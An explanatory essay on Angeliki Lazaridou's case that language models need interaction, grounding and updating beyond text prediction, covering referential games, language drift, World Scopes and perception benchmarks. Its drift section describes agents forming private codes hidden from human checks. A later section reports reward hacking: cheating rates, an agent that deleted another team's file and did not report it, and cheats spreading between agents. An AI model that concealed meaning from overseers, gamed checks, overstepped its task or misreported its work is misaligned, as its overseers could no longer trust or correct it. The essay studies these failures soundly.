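# Angeliki Lazaridou's argument that language models need interaction and grounding beyond text prediction

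## Lazaridou's work and the argument in outline

Angeliki Lazaridou is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who studies how machines can learn to communicate. Since the mid-2010s she has argued, usually with co-authors, that training a system to predict text teaches it how language is put together but not how people use it to get things done. To supplement text prediction, she has worked on letting systems learn by communicating, connecting their words to the world outside the text, and keeping their knowledge up to date. Nearly every chatbot now in use was first trained to predict text, so her argument bears on how much that training can teach and what has to come from elsewhere.

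### Career

According to her early CV, Lazaridou earned a degree in informatics in Athens in 2010 and a master's in computational linguistics at Saarland University in 2012. She then moved to the University of Trento in Italy for a doctorate under the computational linguist Marco Baroni. Many of her papers from 2014 and 2015 connect words with pictures.

Lazaridou's thesis, *From predictive to interactive multimodal language learning* (2016), presents three computer models of how people learn what words mean, each less passive than the one before. The first learner only makes predictions, and nobody communicates with it, but it behaved much like human learners when she tested it on new words. Her case for interaction is compatible with this result, because it never depended on prediction failing at everything. The second learns from recorded interactions between children and their caregivers,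 which carry cues that a text corpus lacks. The third, unfinished at the time, has two agents (programs that act and get feedback on what they did) learning from each other.

According to the biography printed with *On opportunities and challenges on communicating using Large Language Models* (2022), her talk at the dialogue-research conference SIGDIAL, Lazaridou was walking to the lab one day in late 2015 when she realised that interaction and communication should play a key role in teaching agents language. Her publications fit this account. dblp's *Angeliki Lazaridou*, her page in a computer science bibliography, lists a first paper on communication between agents in 2016 and, over the next five years, a run of papers at DeepMind on agents that negotiate, form teams, influence one another or compete.

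She kept her earlier interests. ACL's *Language Team Overview* (2020), a set of slides from DeepMind's language team, lists her in three of its groups: multi-agent communication and dialogue, language and vision, and language and cognitive science. From 2021, her papers address a different problem, which is that a model's knowledge stops when its training data ends. By the SIGDIAL talk, she was spending most of her time on it.

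### Learning from text and learning from use

A language model learns by next-token prediction. The training program shows it the beginning of an existing text, and the model gives a probability to every word (or piece of a word, called a token) that might come next. The program then checks which word did come next and adjusts the model so that this word would have been a little more probable. It repeats the step over a vast body of text. In symbols, for a text of words *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

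−Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁)

Each term is large when the model gives the true next word a low probability. The formula does not refer to a listener or to the writer's purpose.

Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe reinforcement learning as a family of methods that teach a system mainly through reward for succeeding at its task. The system tries something, finds out how well it went, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked, without anyone having to supply the right answer in advance.

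Lazaridou's terms for what these two signals teach about language are structural and functional learning. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, define structural learning as language modelling of the next-word-prediction kind, which takes in the statistics of language without putting the language to any use. Functional learning is driven purely by use: the learner gets a reward when its message brings about the right result. Their formula for it looks surprisingly like the one above:

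−*r* Σ log *p*(*m*ᵢ | *m*₁ … *m*ᵢ₋₁, *u*)

Here *u* is what the speaker sees, and *r* is 1 if the listener acted correctly and −1 if not. A success makes the message more probable next time, and a failure makes it less probable. The larger change is that the formula now scores a message *m* that the speaker itself produced and tried out on a listener, instead of words *w* from a person's text.

Suppose there are two blue cups on a table, one of them chipped, and a woman wants a stranger to pass her the unchipped one. "Could you pass me the blue cup?" is good English and describes the cup truthfully, but the stranger still has to guess which one she wants. Nothing in a structural learner's training discourages this sentence, which resembles thousands of others in its corpus. A functional learner is rewarded only when the stranger passes the right cup, so over many attempts it should learn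 to mention the chip.

Reward alone also has a weakness. If the speaker always practised with the same partner, the two could settle on any noise to mean "the undamaged one". The speaker would get the cup every time, but a stranger wouldn't understand the noise. Structural learning supplies words that strangers already share, so Lazaridou and her co-authors want both a text-trained model for how to say things and reward for choosing what to say.

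### The argument

Laid out in order, the position comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. People use words to coordinate with one another and to make things happen.
2. Predicting text teaches a model the structure of language but not this use of it.
3. Communication relies on shared experience, much of which text leaves out.
4. The world changes and so does the way people talk about it, so a model fixed at one date goes stale.

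Conclusion: agents that people can rely on need interaction, grounding and updating as well as text prediction. (Grounding means connecting language to something outside the text, such as perception, action or other people.)

This is a reconstruction of an argument whose premises come from a thesis, several joint papers and a series of talk abstracts written between 2016 and 2022. Lazaridou stressed different premises at different times.

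The first two premises both appear in Lazaridou's *Emergence of (linguistic communication) through multi-agent interactions*, a workshop talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. Lazaridou and colleagues repeat them in 2020 and trace the idea that speaking is a way of acting to the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and J. L. Austin and the psychologist Herbert Clark. The third premise goes back to Lazaridou's thesis, where she starts from the rich perceptual input around people when they learn a word. *Experience Grounds Language*, which she wrote in 2020 with Yonatan Bisk and ten others, states it most fully. The fourth premise comes last, in a 2021 talk and in a joint paper from the same year that later appeared as *Mind the Gap*.

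Premises 2, 3 and 4 are independent. Each concerns something that text prediction leaves out and has its own remedy, so someone could reject the claim about shared experience and still accept that models go out of date. Models go out of date because their training stops at a certain date, and a developer could address this by training on newer text, which is still text prediction. The complaint about use concerns the training signal itself, and more text of the same kind would not obviously address it.

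The premises also do not establish that language models need interaction and grounding, because showing that text prediction omits something does not show that a particular remedy is the only one. In the cup example, a model that had read enough accounts of people telling similar objects apart might mention the chip without ever having been rewarded for it. Experiments could test whether this happens.

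### How the emphasis moved

The 2018 abstract discusses text-trained models mainly for contrast. Lazaridou calls them "an excellent way to learn general statistical associations" between symbols, but says they do not capture that people have intentions and use words to pursue them. She then describes two studies of agents that develop their own means of communication. In one, agents build enough common ground to talk about objects, which they perceive either as lists of features or as raw pixels. In the other, the agents are self-interested.

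Lazaridou's talk *Multi-agent language games for language learning*, given in Edinburgh on Tuesday 21 May (probably 2019, when that date fell on a Tuesday), opens with the same case almost word for word, but the goal has shifted from communication among agents to natural language. She presents language games as a way to learn to use natural language from less data. Her biography for the event describes interactive methods as a way to minimise the use of supervised language data, meaning examples labelled with the right answer.

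A year later, Lazaridou was more openly critical of her own field. At a 2020 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, she promised to cover the "common headaches (or perhaps limitations)" of emergent communication, the study of codes that agents invent because sharing information earns them reward. She named experimental set-up and evaluation as problem areas, and asked how to make such work relevant to agents that talk with people in ordinary language. In its ACL slides that summer, DeepMind's language team raised the related possibility of using large pre-trained language models as a key component of dialogue systems.

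Language models, previously marginal in Lazaridou's work, are the main subject of *Pitfalls of static language modelling*, her seminar at Stanford on 11 February 2021. The abstract does not mention intentions or coordination. She objects that researchers build training and test sets from overlapping periods, which hides how badly models cope with text written after their training ends. Making the models larger did not by itself solve the problem, but continually updating them slowed the decline in performance.

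Lazaridou takes this further in an undated Oxford talk, *Keeping language models in sync with the real world*. The talk is probably from about 2022, because it introduces models that consult a commercial search engine, and dblp lists her paper on those models under that year. She compares two ways of keeping a model current: changing the model itself as new data arrives, or storing knowledge in separate parts that are easier to replace. She then offers web search as a step towards more open-ended systems.

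Lazaridou brings the two lines of work together in her SIGDIAL talk of 8 September 2022. She credits large language models with "a new set of impressive capabilities", from human-like text to simple conversations of a few turns. What remains unsolved, she says, is "goal-driven, safe and factual dialogues". "Goal-driven" reflects her earlier concern with function, and "factual" is close to her newer work on keeping models current. Her tone is very different from 2018. She suggests building on the models' strengths and fixing their weaknesses, and doesn't imply that the field took a wrong turn.

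Earlier that year she had been one of five interviewees in *Speaking of intelligence* (2022), a 25 January episode of DeepMind's podcast, presented by Hannah Fry. It was about whether teaching a computer about language is enough to create artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. The published description doesn't attribute an answer to any of the five.

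The SIGDIAL abstract is the latest statement of the position found in a search running to 2026. Several generations of models have followed it, and neither the abstract nor her later technical work establishes what she now thinks text prediction can or cannot do. *Gemini* (Anil, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023), on Google's family of models that handle images and sound as well as text, lists her as co-lead for evaluation with Orhan Firat. It also lists leads for reinforcement learning techniques, human data and tool use, so the project had people working on much of what she had called for in earlier papers. Her other 2023 and 2024 publications in dblp include work on populations of communicating agents, on language models that keep learning, and on testing how models handle very long inputs.

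### Two readings of the claim

The strong version of Lazaridou's argument is that no amount of text, however varied, will produce a system that communicates well through text prediction alone. A weaker version treats text prediction as a useful component that needs supplements. Her joint papers contain both versions, published within weeks of each other.

Lazaridou and Baroni make the strong version of the argument in their survey of June 2020. They write that passive exposure to any amount of data cannot "by definition" teach an agent to act or interact, even when the data record other people's interactions. If learning to interact simply means learning through interaction, this is true but doesn't establish anything about what a text-trained model can do. If it means becoming able to interact well, the claim is empirical, and a definition can't settle it. A transcript of people asking for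 cups, for example, contains information about which requests worked. The survey's practical evidence was that chatbots were still "extremely limited", but this described the systems of 2020. Two years later, Lazaridou was describing a new generation much more favorably.

The weaker version appears in the May 2020 paper, where Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that neither structural nor functional learning is adequate alone. They treat the language model as a good prior, a starting stock of knowledge about how English works, and use reward to steer it towards the task. That design would make little sense if text prediction taught nothing useful for communication. They also expect better language models to improve the combined system.

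Lazaridou wrote both papers with co-authors, so her talk abstracts are a better guide to her own position, and they lean towards the weaker reading. In the 2018 abstract, she describes what existing models failed to capture but doesn't rule out that later models might capture it. In the 2022 abstract, she assumes that large language models will be part of the answer. The weaker reading is also enough to support the conclusion that reliable agents need interaction, grounding and updating "as well as" text prediction. It is easier to defend, but it leaves open how much each of these three adds, and that amount could shrink as the text-trained part of the agent improves.

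## Learning language by using it

Lazaridou's early experiments on emergent communication used only reward, without any text. Researchers usually study such invented codes with a referential game, in which a speaker describes a target and a listener must pick it out from alternatives.

### Codes for photographs

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, built such a game from photographs of 463 kinds of object. In each round, both agents see two photographs, say of a beaver and a bayonet, and the sender is also shown which one is the target. The sender then sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100 symbols, which have no meaning at the start. The receiver, which sees the photographs in random order, picks one, and both agents score a point if the choice is right.

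After 50,000 training games, the agents succeeded 99% or 100% of the time in every version of this set-up. It was harder to tell what the symbols meant. One type of sender used only two of them, which roughly separated living things from everything else. Another used up to 58. The researchers grouped objects by the symbol the sender most often used for them, then compared the groups with ordinary categories such as "mammal" and "weapon". In the best case, 46% of the objects belonged to the most common category in their group, 27 percentage points above chance.

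The researchers then made it harder for the agents to rely on incidental details in the photographs. The sender might see a Chihuahua while the receiver saw a Boston terrier, so a signal meaning "dog" would still work but one meaning "brown patch in the corner" would not. The agents still coordinated, and the results suggested to the researchers that the symbols captured general properties of objects.

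Two years later, Baroni returned to the question with a new co-author and reached the opposite conclusion. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt both games and tested the trained agents on random noise, which depicts no objects. Agents from the original game scored 95% and agents from the harder game scored 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents from the harder game had scored only 83% on new photographs in the game they were trained for.

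The agents could do this because they only had to tell two inputs apart. For example, the sender could send symbol 7 if the target has the higher value on some measurement and symbol 12 if it has the lower one. This rule works for any pair of inputs, though neither symbol names anything. Bouchacourt and Baroni found evidence that the sender made such comparisons. When they swapped which of two noise inputs was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. The agents' internal representations had also moved away from human categories. The representations of two avocados started out similar and became dissimilar, while those of a cabin and a telephone became nearly identical.

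*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) compares these signals to hash-codes, short strings computed from raw data regardless of what the data depict. In that study's game, the receiver has to find the target among 128 images, so a message has to carry much more information.

The agents learned to tell two inputs apart, which is what they were rewarded for, so the noise result doesn't show that reward failed. *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016), which studied a forerunner of the game, had already warned that a successful code might not match the meanings of human words.

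The 2016 photograph study also tried a remedy. For half of its training, the sender learned to label photographs with their ordinary English names. The researchers then replaced the receiver with people, who saw a word from the sender and two images. They chose correctly 68% of the time, often by association. For example, all ten people who saw the word "dolphin" picked an image of the sea. The result is encouraging but somewhat inflated, because the researchers used only pairs on which the agent receiver had already succeeded. The sender learned the words from human labels and learned through reward to put them to use.

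### Choosing what to say

The 2020 study by Lazaridou and colleagues extends this combination to whole sentences. It uses cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny, and each scene has about six captions written by people. The speaker sees two pictures, a target and a distractor (the one the listener must not choose), and produces a sentence. The listener then picks a picture.

The researchers first tested how well human speakers could communicate using just true descriptions. On the difficult pairs, where the pictures were similar, listeners picked the right picture 81% of the time when the speaker sent a random caption of the target, and 97% when the speaker could see both pictures and choose a suitable caption. Each figure comes from only 50 rounds, but the gap supports the first premise, that good communication takes more than correct English and a true statement.

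The team then compared several artificial speakers, collecting 400 human judgements for each. The speakers trained with an artificial listener that was also learning. The table shows their success on the difficult pairs.

| Speaker | With its own trained listener | With human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 98% | 50% |
| Plain captioner, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captioner after reward fine-tuning | 82% | 62% |
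| The same, with a penalty for leaving normal language | 79% | 69% |
| "Noisy channel" reranker | 83% | 86% |

The speaker trained only on reward communicated almost perfectly with its partner, but people did no better with it than the 50% expected by chance. Fine-tuning the captioner with reward also made it worse at communicating with people. Penalizing it for departing from its original word probabilities reduced this decline but did not eliminate it.

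The reranker did better because reward never changed its knowledge of English. It works as follows:

1. Train a captioner to predict the words of human captions from a picture, then freeze it.
2. Sample 20 captions for the target picture.
3. Score each caption *s* by multiplying two probabilities: *p*(target | *s*, both images) × *p*(*s* | target image).
4. Send the caption with the best score.
5. Use reward to adjust the scorer, depending on whether the listener picked the right picture.

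The first probability is the speaker's estimate, learned from reward, of how likely a listener is to choose the target after reading the caption. The second comes from the captioner and favours sentences that a person might write about the picture.

Suppose both pictures show Mike and Jenny by a fire, but only the target has a bear in it. The captioner might give "Mike and Jenny sit by a fire" a probability of 0.6 and "A bear is scaring Mike and Jenny" 0.4 (the numbers are invented). The first caption fits both pictures, so its listener probability is 0.5 and its score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The second has a listener probability of 0.9 and scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The speaker therefore uses the second caption, although the captioner gave the first a higher probability.

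This result gives premise 2 limited support. The plain captioner wasn't given the distractor, so nothing in its input indicated that the bear mattered. Its 78% is therefore a poor guide to how well prediction could do given both pictures. A simple rule with no reward training also did well. It picked the human-written caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions, and people succeeded with it 87% of the time. The study shows that reward can teach a speaker to take the listener's choices into account without examples of people playing the game, but not that reward is the only way to do so.

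The reranker is also limited by its samples. If none of the 20 captions mentions the bear, better scoring won't help. Lazaridou and her co-authors expected this to be a serious problem with general-purpose language models, whose samples might not fit the situation at all.

### Language drift

The speakers that did badly with people had moved away from human language. Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of this language drift.

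Structural drift is a loss of grammar or fluency. After reward fine-tuning without the penalty, one speaker's message was essentially "it is camping" with the last word repeated many times. An ordinary language model detects this drift easily because it gives such a message a very low probability.

Semantic drift leaves the sentence readable but changes what its words refer to. One speaker produced "the tent is in the tree", apparently using "tree" to mean the ground. A model that predicts captions from pictures can detect many of these errors.

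Pragmatic drift is harder to detect, because the sentence can be fluent and true. In one test, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess which one was meant, yet the agent listener chose correctly. The researchers suggest the two agents had settled on an extra meaning for the sentence, perhaps that the hat was yellow or even that the target picture had a certain brightness.

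They isolated this effect with a related reranker that could choose only among human-written captions of the target, so its English was always good and its statements true. When the researchers used reward to adjust only the reranker, the agent listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. They then used reward to adjust the speaker's image-processing network too, and finally the listener's. Agent success rose to 96%, while human success fell modestly to 88%, even though people had written all the captions.

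The result also matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A model rewarded by a non-human partner can learn a private code. If a developer trains one model on another's judgments and lets both adapt, the score may rise only because the models have become better at interpreting each other's messages. Checking the messages for grammar and truth would not reveal this. In the 2020 study, the problem became apparent only with human listeners.

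Training the listener on well-chosen human captions beforehand and then freezing it partly solved the problem, because the listener could no longer adapt to the speaker. Human success with the fine-tuned, penalised captioner rose from 69% to 75%, still below the 78% for the captioner trained without reward. Success with the noisy channel reranker barely changed, at 87%, so how the reward was used mattered at least as much as which listener provided it.

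### Can text teach intentions?

The main objection to premise 2 comes from Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT who co-wrote *Experience Grounds Language* with Lazaridou and others. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), he points out that people write for a purpose. Their beliefs and goals affect which word comes next, so a model can predict better by inferring them. On this view, a text corpus is a vast record of language in use, and prediction can teach a model something about use even though nobody rewards it for communicating.

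Andreas illustrates the idea with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, others believe a different set, and the rest believe both. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 short articles that didn't identify their authors. Halfway through an article, the network's internal state revealed the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the state typical of one type, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

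Larger models give similar results. Andreas describes a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Forcing that unit up or down changed the tone of the text the network wrote. In another study, researchers asked language models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of the answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% with a prompt that contained conspiracy theories.

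These experiments are good evidence that prediction teaches more than grammar. They are less direct evidence about communication, because none of them measured whether a listener understood. Some of Andreas's most striking examples, such as a story in which a physicist and a novice make different predictions, come from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, so they can't show what text prediction does alone. Andreas acknowledges that the representations found so far are "narrow slices useful for specific tasks".

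Lazaridou's earlier joint papers suggest a reply. A corpus contains text from both careful and careless speakers, and a good predictor must be able to continue either. It may be capable of a careful request for the unchipped cup and still produce a careless one, because both are common. Something has to make it choose the careful wording, and a reward for being understood can do that. The 2020 reranker is a small example, since the captioner could already produce the helpful sentence and the system learned from reward when to choose it.

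The reply counters the claim that prediction is enough, but it concedes a lot. A prompt can also select a speaker without a reward, as in the Professor Smith example. Andreas's examples refute the strong version of premise 2, that text teaches nothing about use. They don't refute the weaker version, and Andreas comes close to endorsing it by describing text-only training as a possible scaffold for "efficient interactive grounded training". The 2016 photograph study likewise ended by recommending that predictive learning be kept as a building block. The remaining dispute is about how much models can learn from interaction beyond what they learn from text.

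### Reward training in current models

Developers of leading models now use reinforcement learning after pretraining, the initial stage of text prediction, so we can ask how much reward adds. Lazaridou does not compare this practice with her argument in the work discussed here. The usual score for pretraining is its loss, the text-prediction formula given earlier, averaged over text the model has not seen. Perplexity expresses the loss on another scale, and lower is better for both.

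Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning stage, where Anthropic's models learn skills such as solving science problems, writing code and being helpful. A Chinese news report on the essay, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, meaning it predicted text better, but scored 137 against o3's 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

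By contrast, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The reranker fits this description well, since every sentence it sent came from the captioner. But these techniques can still account for much of the improvement in models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that when their text prediction gets no better, reasoning models with publicly available weights still improve about half as fast as the best such models do overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

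These figures support the general point that a text-prediction score leaves out much of what makes a model capable, but they are weaker support for Lazaridou's point about communication. A model can earn reward for a correct proof or a working program without having to communicate clearly, and reasoning models also gain from doing more computation before they answer. A more direct test would start with copies of one pretrained model, reward some for success in whole conversations with people, and compare them with an unrewarded copy given a good prompt.

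Current agents also have a problem that resembles the private codes. In reward hacking, a system passes the check on its work without doing what the check was meant to measure. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes one of the failures. An agent assigned to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

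As with "Mike has a hat", the measured goal differs from the human purpose. This is only a parallel, and Gray Swan's test doesn't identify what caused the cheating. But according to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. The wide range of cheating rates suggests that reward training need not lead to much cheating, and that the amount depends heavily on how developers do the training.

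Agents can also learn bad habits from one another without any new reward. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Most also copied a cheat labeled "rejected". The mechanism differs from that in Lazaridou's games, where reward gradually shaped both partners. But it is another reason for caution about letting agents learn mainly from each other, since a bad habit can spread even after a reviewer has caught it.

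## Grounding words in perception, action and social life

Lazaridou's third premise is that communication also relies on shared experience, much of which people never write down. In the cup example, both people have to know what a chip is and why someone might not want to drink from a chipped cup, but neither would think to mention it.

In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Yonatan Bisk, Ari Holtzman, Jesse Thomason and nine co-authors, including Lazaridou, attribute this gap to reporting bias, meaning that people leave the obvious unwritten because they assume everyone sees and hears the same things. This position paper has no experiments of its own. Lazaridou is not one of its three lead authors, so she may not hold every view in it.

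### The five World Scopes

Bisk and colleagues sort language learners into five levels, called World Scopes, by what the learners can access. They also set a minimum condition for the last three levels.

| World Scope | What it adds | Minimum condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Corpus | A modest, curated collection of text | None given |
| 2. Internet | In the limit, everything people have written | None given |
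| 3. Perception | Sights, sounds and touch | The learner cannot succeed at its task without perceiving |
| 4. Embodiment | Acting and finding out what happens | Nobody could list all its possible actions and their consequences |
| 5. Social | Using words to affect other people | The learner cannot achieve its goals without cooperating with a human |

One of their questions, whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana, illustrates the first four levels. A learner with a small corpus might know only that these are nouns for things people can hold. With the whole internet, it may know that oranges and baseballs both roll, but not how their size, surface and softness compare. Pictures and video would help with softness, but the learner could still misjudge how much force is involved, because people treat baseballs much more roughly than oranges. A learner that has handled all three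 can understand both answers, because the orange and the baseball have a similar weight and texture, while the orange and the banana both have peel and are edible.

They also ask whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make a better frisbee. They expect even a learner with endless hours of video to fail, because it has never thrown different objects and learned how speed and shape create lift.

Bisk and colleagues illustrate the social level with an example from Austin, in which someone has written "BULL" on a fence beside a large field. A reader has to infer that the word is a warning and that the bull is on the other side of the fence. Bisk and colleagues think a learner can discover what words do to people only by taking part in conversations, which makes the social level similar to premise 2.

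The conditions describe a learner's situation, not how much it understands, so a text-only model that answered the frisbee question perfectly would still be at level 2. A robot in a simulated house doesn't reach level 4 if a programmer could list everything it might do. Two artificial agents playing a referential game don't reach level 5, because neither needs a human.

### Can text-only models answer such questions?

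The paper makes three claims that are easy to confuse. The performance claim is that text-only models will answer questions like these badly. The efficiency claim is that they will learn more slowly than models that can also see and act. The meaning claim is that their words lack meaning, which could be true even if they answered every question correctly.

The performance claim is a prediction. In 2020, part of the case for it was that making models larger seemed to bring diminishing returns. Bisk and colleagues cited LAMBADA, a test Lazaridou had helped create in 2016, in which a model reads a passage and guesses the last word. Models with 1.5 billion, 8.3 billion and 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored within a few points of each other, all below 68%. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gained another 8 points but still missed about a quarter of the words.

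Later results on LAMBADA provide only limited evidence about premise 3. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), a comparison of training methods, models with 520 million parameters scored 50% to 52% after training on the smallest amount of text and about 60% after training on the largest, so more text was still helping. But these are small research models, and their scores don't indicate how the leading ones would do. LAMBADA also tests premise 3 only indirectly, since a model can guess the wrong word because it lost track of the passage, not because it lacks experience of the world.

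The same comparison includes PIQA, a test of physical common sense that Bisk helped to create. It is entirely in text and offers two answers to each question, so guessing scores 50%. Models with 130 million parameters scored 63% after training on 2 billion tokens and 68% after 21 billion. Even these tiny models learned something about the physical world from reading, though they were far from mastering it.

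A similar prediction from 2020 has fared badly. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagined a brilliant octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and starts replying itself. They expected it to fail on questions about objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) pointed out that language models were by then often giving plausible replies to such questions, although a plausible reply need not describe a catapult that works.

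Coelho Mollo and Millière also review experiments on how much perceptual structure models recover from text. In one from 2022, researchers gave GPT-3 some colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that set the red, green and blue on a screen. GPT-3 then did well at producing codes for other colours. The researchers also drew small worlds out of text characters and used a few to show GPT-3 what "left" or "north" meant. GPT-3 could apply the words in new worlds, even rotated ones, but smaller models could not.

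Another team estimated the GPS coordinates of cities from language models' internal representations. The estimates were better than chance, and larger models gave better results. A different team compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images, and found that a simple linear mapping could translate between their representations.

Web pages contain some of this information as colour codes and coordinates. The experiments still count against the performance claim, because that claim is about what a model can learn from writing. They do leave a role for perception, though a smaller one. Text can teach a model that red is closer to orange than to green, and a few examples from outside the text could then be enough to connect the whole set of colour words to actual colours.

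The prediction was therefore too pessimistic, at least if it meant that text-only models never acquire this kind of knowledge. How much text-only models still miss is now hard to measure, because the leading models also train on images. The orange and frisbee questions are also less useful now, because they have been in print since 2020 and a model may have been trained on text about them.

### What models with vision get wrong

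Models that process images reach the third World Scope on visual tasks, but their results are uneven. In *PhysicsMind*, a January 2026 test of simple mechanics in pictures, accuracy ranged from 25%, about what random guessing would score, to 85%. GPT-5 had the best overall scores on balance and levers, at 70% for each. Access to images had not given these models dependable physical common sense.

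Some tasks that require repeated looking were much harder. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) includes tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems, while three people averaged 96%. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, despite its strong results in reasoning and coding.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and when a model had to get all four right on four tries each, the average for the top five fell to 85.8%.

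Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning before answering helped far less with these than with text and symbolic tasks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%.

The 73% figure partly reflects how many questions include an image (316 of 544). If errors had been spread evenly, those questions would have produced 58% of them. A rough calculation gives at least 1.9 times as many errors per image question as per text question, which is a real weakness but a smaller one than 73% might suggest. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam deliberately concentrates on weak spots. Faisal (2026),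 in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt.

The exam shows that models have trouble getting information out of pictures, not that understanding language requires perception. A blind person would also fail the neon-sign question while understanding every word of it, and a model can overlook the steam above a mug without being confused about what "steam" means. The small benefit from extra reasoning fits this explanation, because thinking longer about a question won't supply the colour of a letter if the model hasn't picked it up from the image.

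To test the link to language, researchers would need to compare models trained with and without images on questions asked entirely in words. Kelly and colleagues did not make this comparison because they were studying reliability. If anything, their results are mild evidence against a strong version of premise 3, because the same models are excellent at language but unreliable at vision.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) comes closer to the kind of knowledge Bisk and colleagues had in mind. It sorts 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles, attributing 53% to perception, only 5% to abstract reasoning, and 41% to "latent inference", which roughly means working out what a picture implies but doesn't show. People may rely on unwritten experience for such inferences, but the breakdown doesn't establish whether the models failed for lack of it.

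### Learning efficiency

A text-only model might eventually get every answer right, but only after training on far more text than a learner that could see and act would need. Bisk and colleagues argue that combining the senses multiplies the information in each example. They also argue that text prediction does little to make a model learn that a speaker has a stable identity and state of mind, because learning this isn't an efficient way to lower perplexity.

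Most of their evidence comes from child development. They cite research suggesting that children need perception as well as speech to learn language, and that children struggle to apply what they learn from books and tablets to the physical world. They also note that one computer system for learning words trained on 1.6 billion tokens in 2013, and another on 840 billion a year later.

This makes the efficiency claim plausible but does not isolate the effect of perception, since children differ from language models in many ways besides their senses. A better test would train two identical models on the same text, add images or actions for one, and measure how much text each needed to reach the same score. Even a large difference would show only that perception helps. That help might matter a great deal for a language with little written text but hardly at all for English.

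### Whether the words refer to anything

The claim about meaning is harder to test because a correct answer doesn't refute it. Bisk and colleagues write that models searching for patterns in text find co-occurrences "void of meaning", though elsewhere they accept that text provides powerful signals for learning some aspects of meaning. Bender and Koller go further, arguing that a system trained only on form (words and their arrangement) cannot learn meaning even in principle. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, and the octopus in their thought experiment receives only the expressions.

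In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask the narrower question of whether the word "Peano" in a model's output refers to the mathematician. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about Peano, which states that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this, so when Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano. His word must therefore refer to Peano, even though Luke knows nothing of substance about him. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, it wouldn't be about anyone.

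On this view, Luke differs from the ants because he got the word from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. A language model gets its words from the same community's writing, so its lack of contact with Peano is no more of an obstacle than Luke's. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model counts as a member of the community, and they don't claim to have proved that the words do refer.

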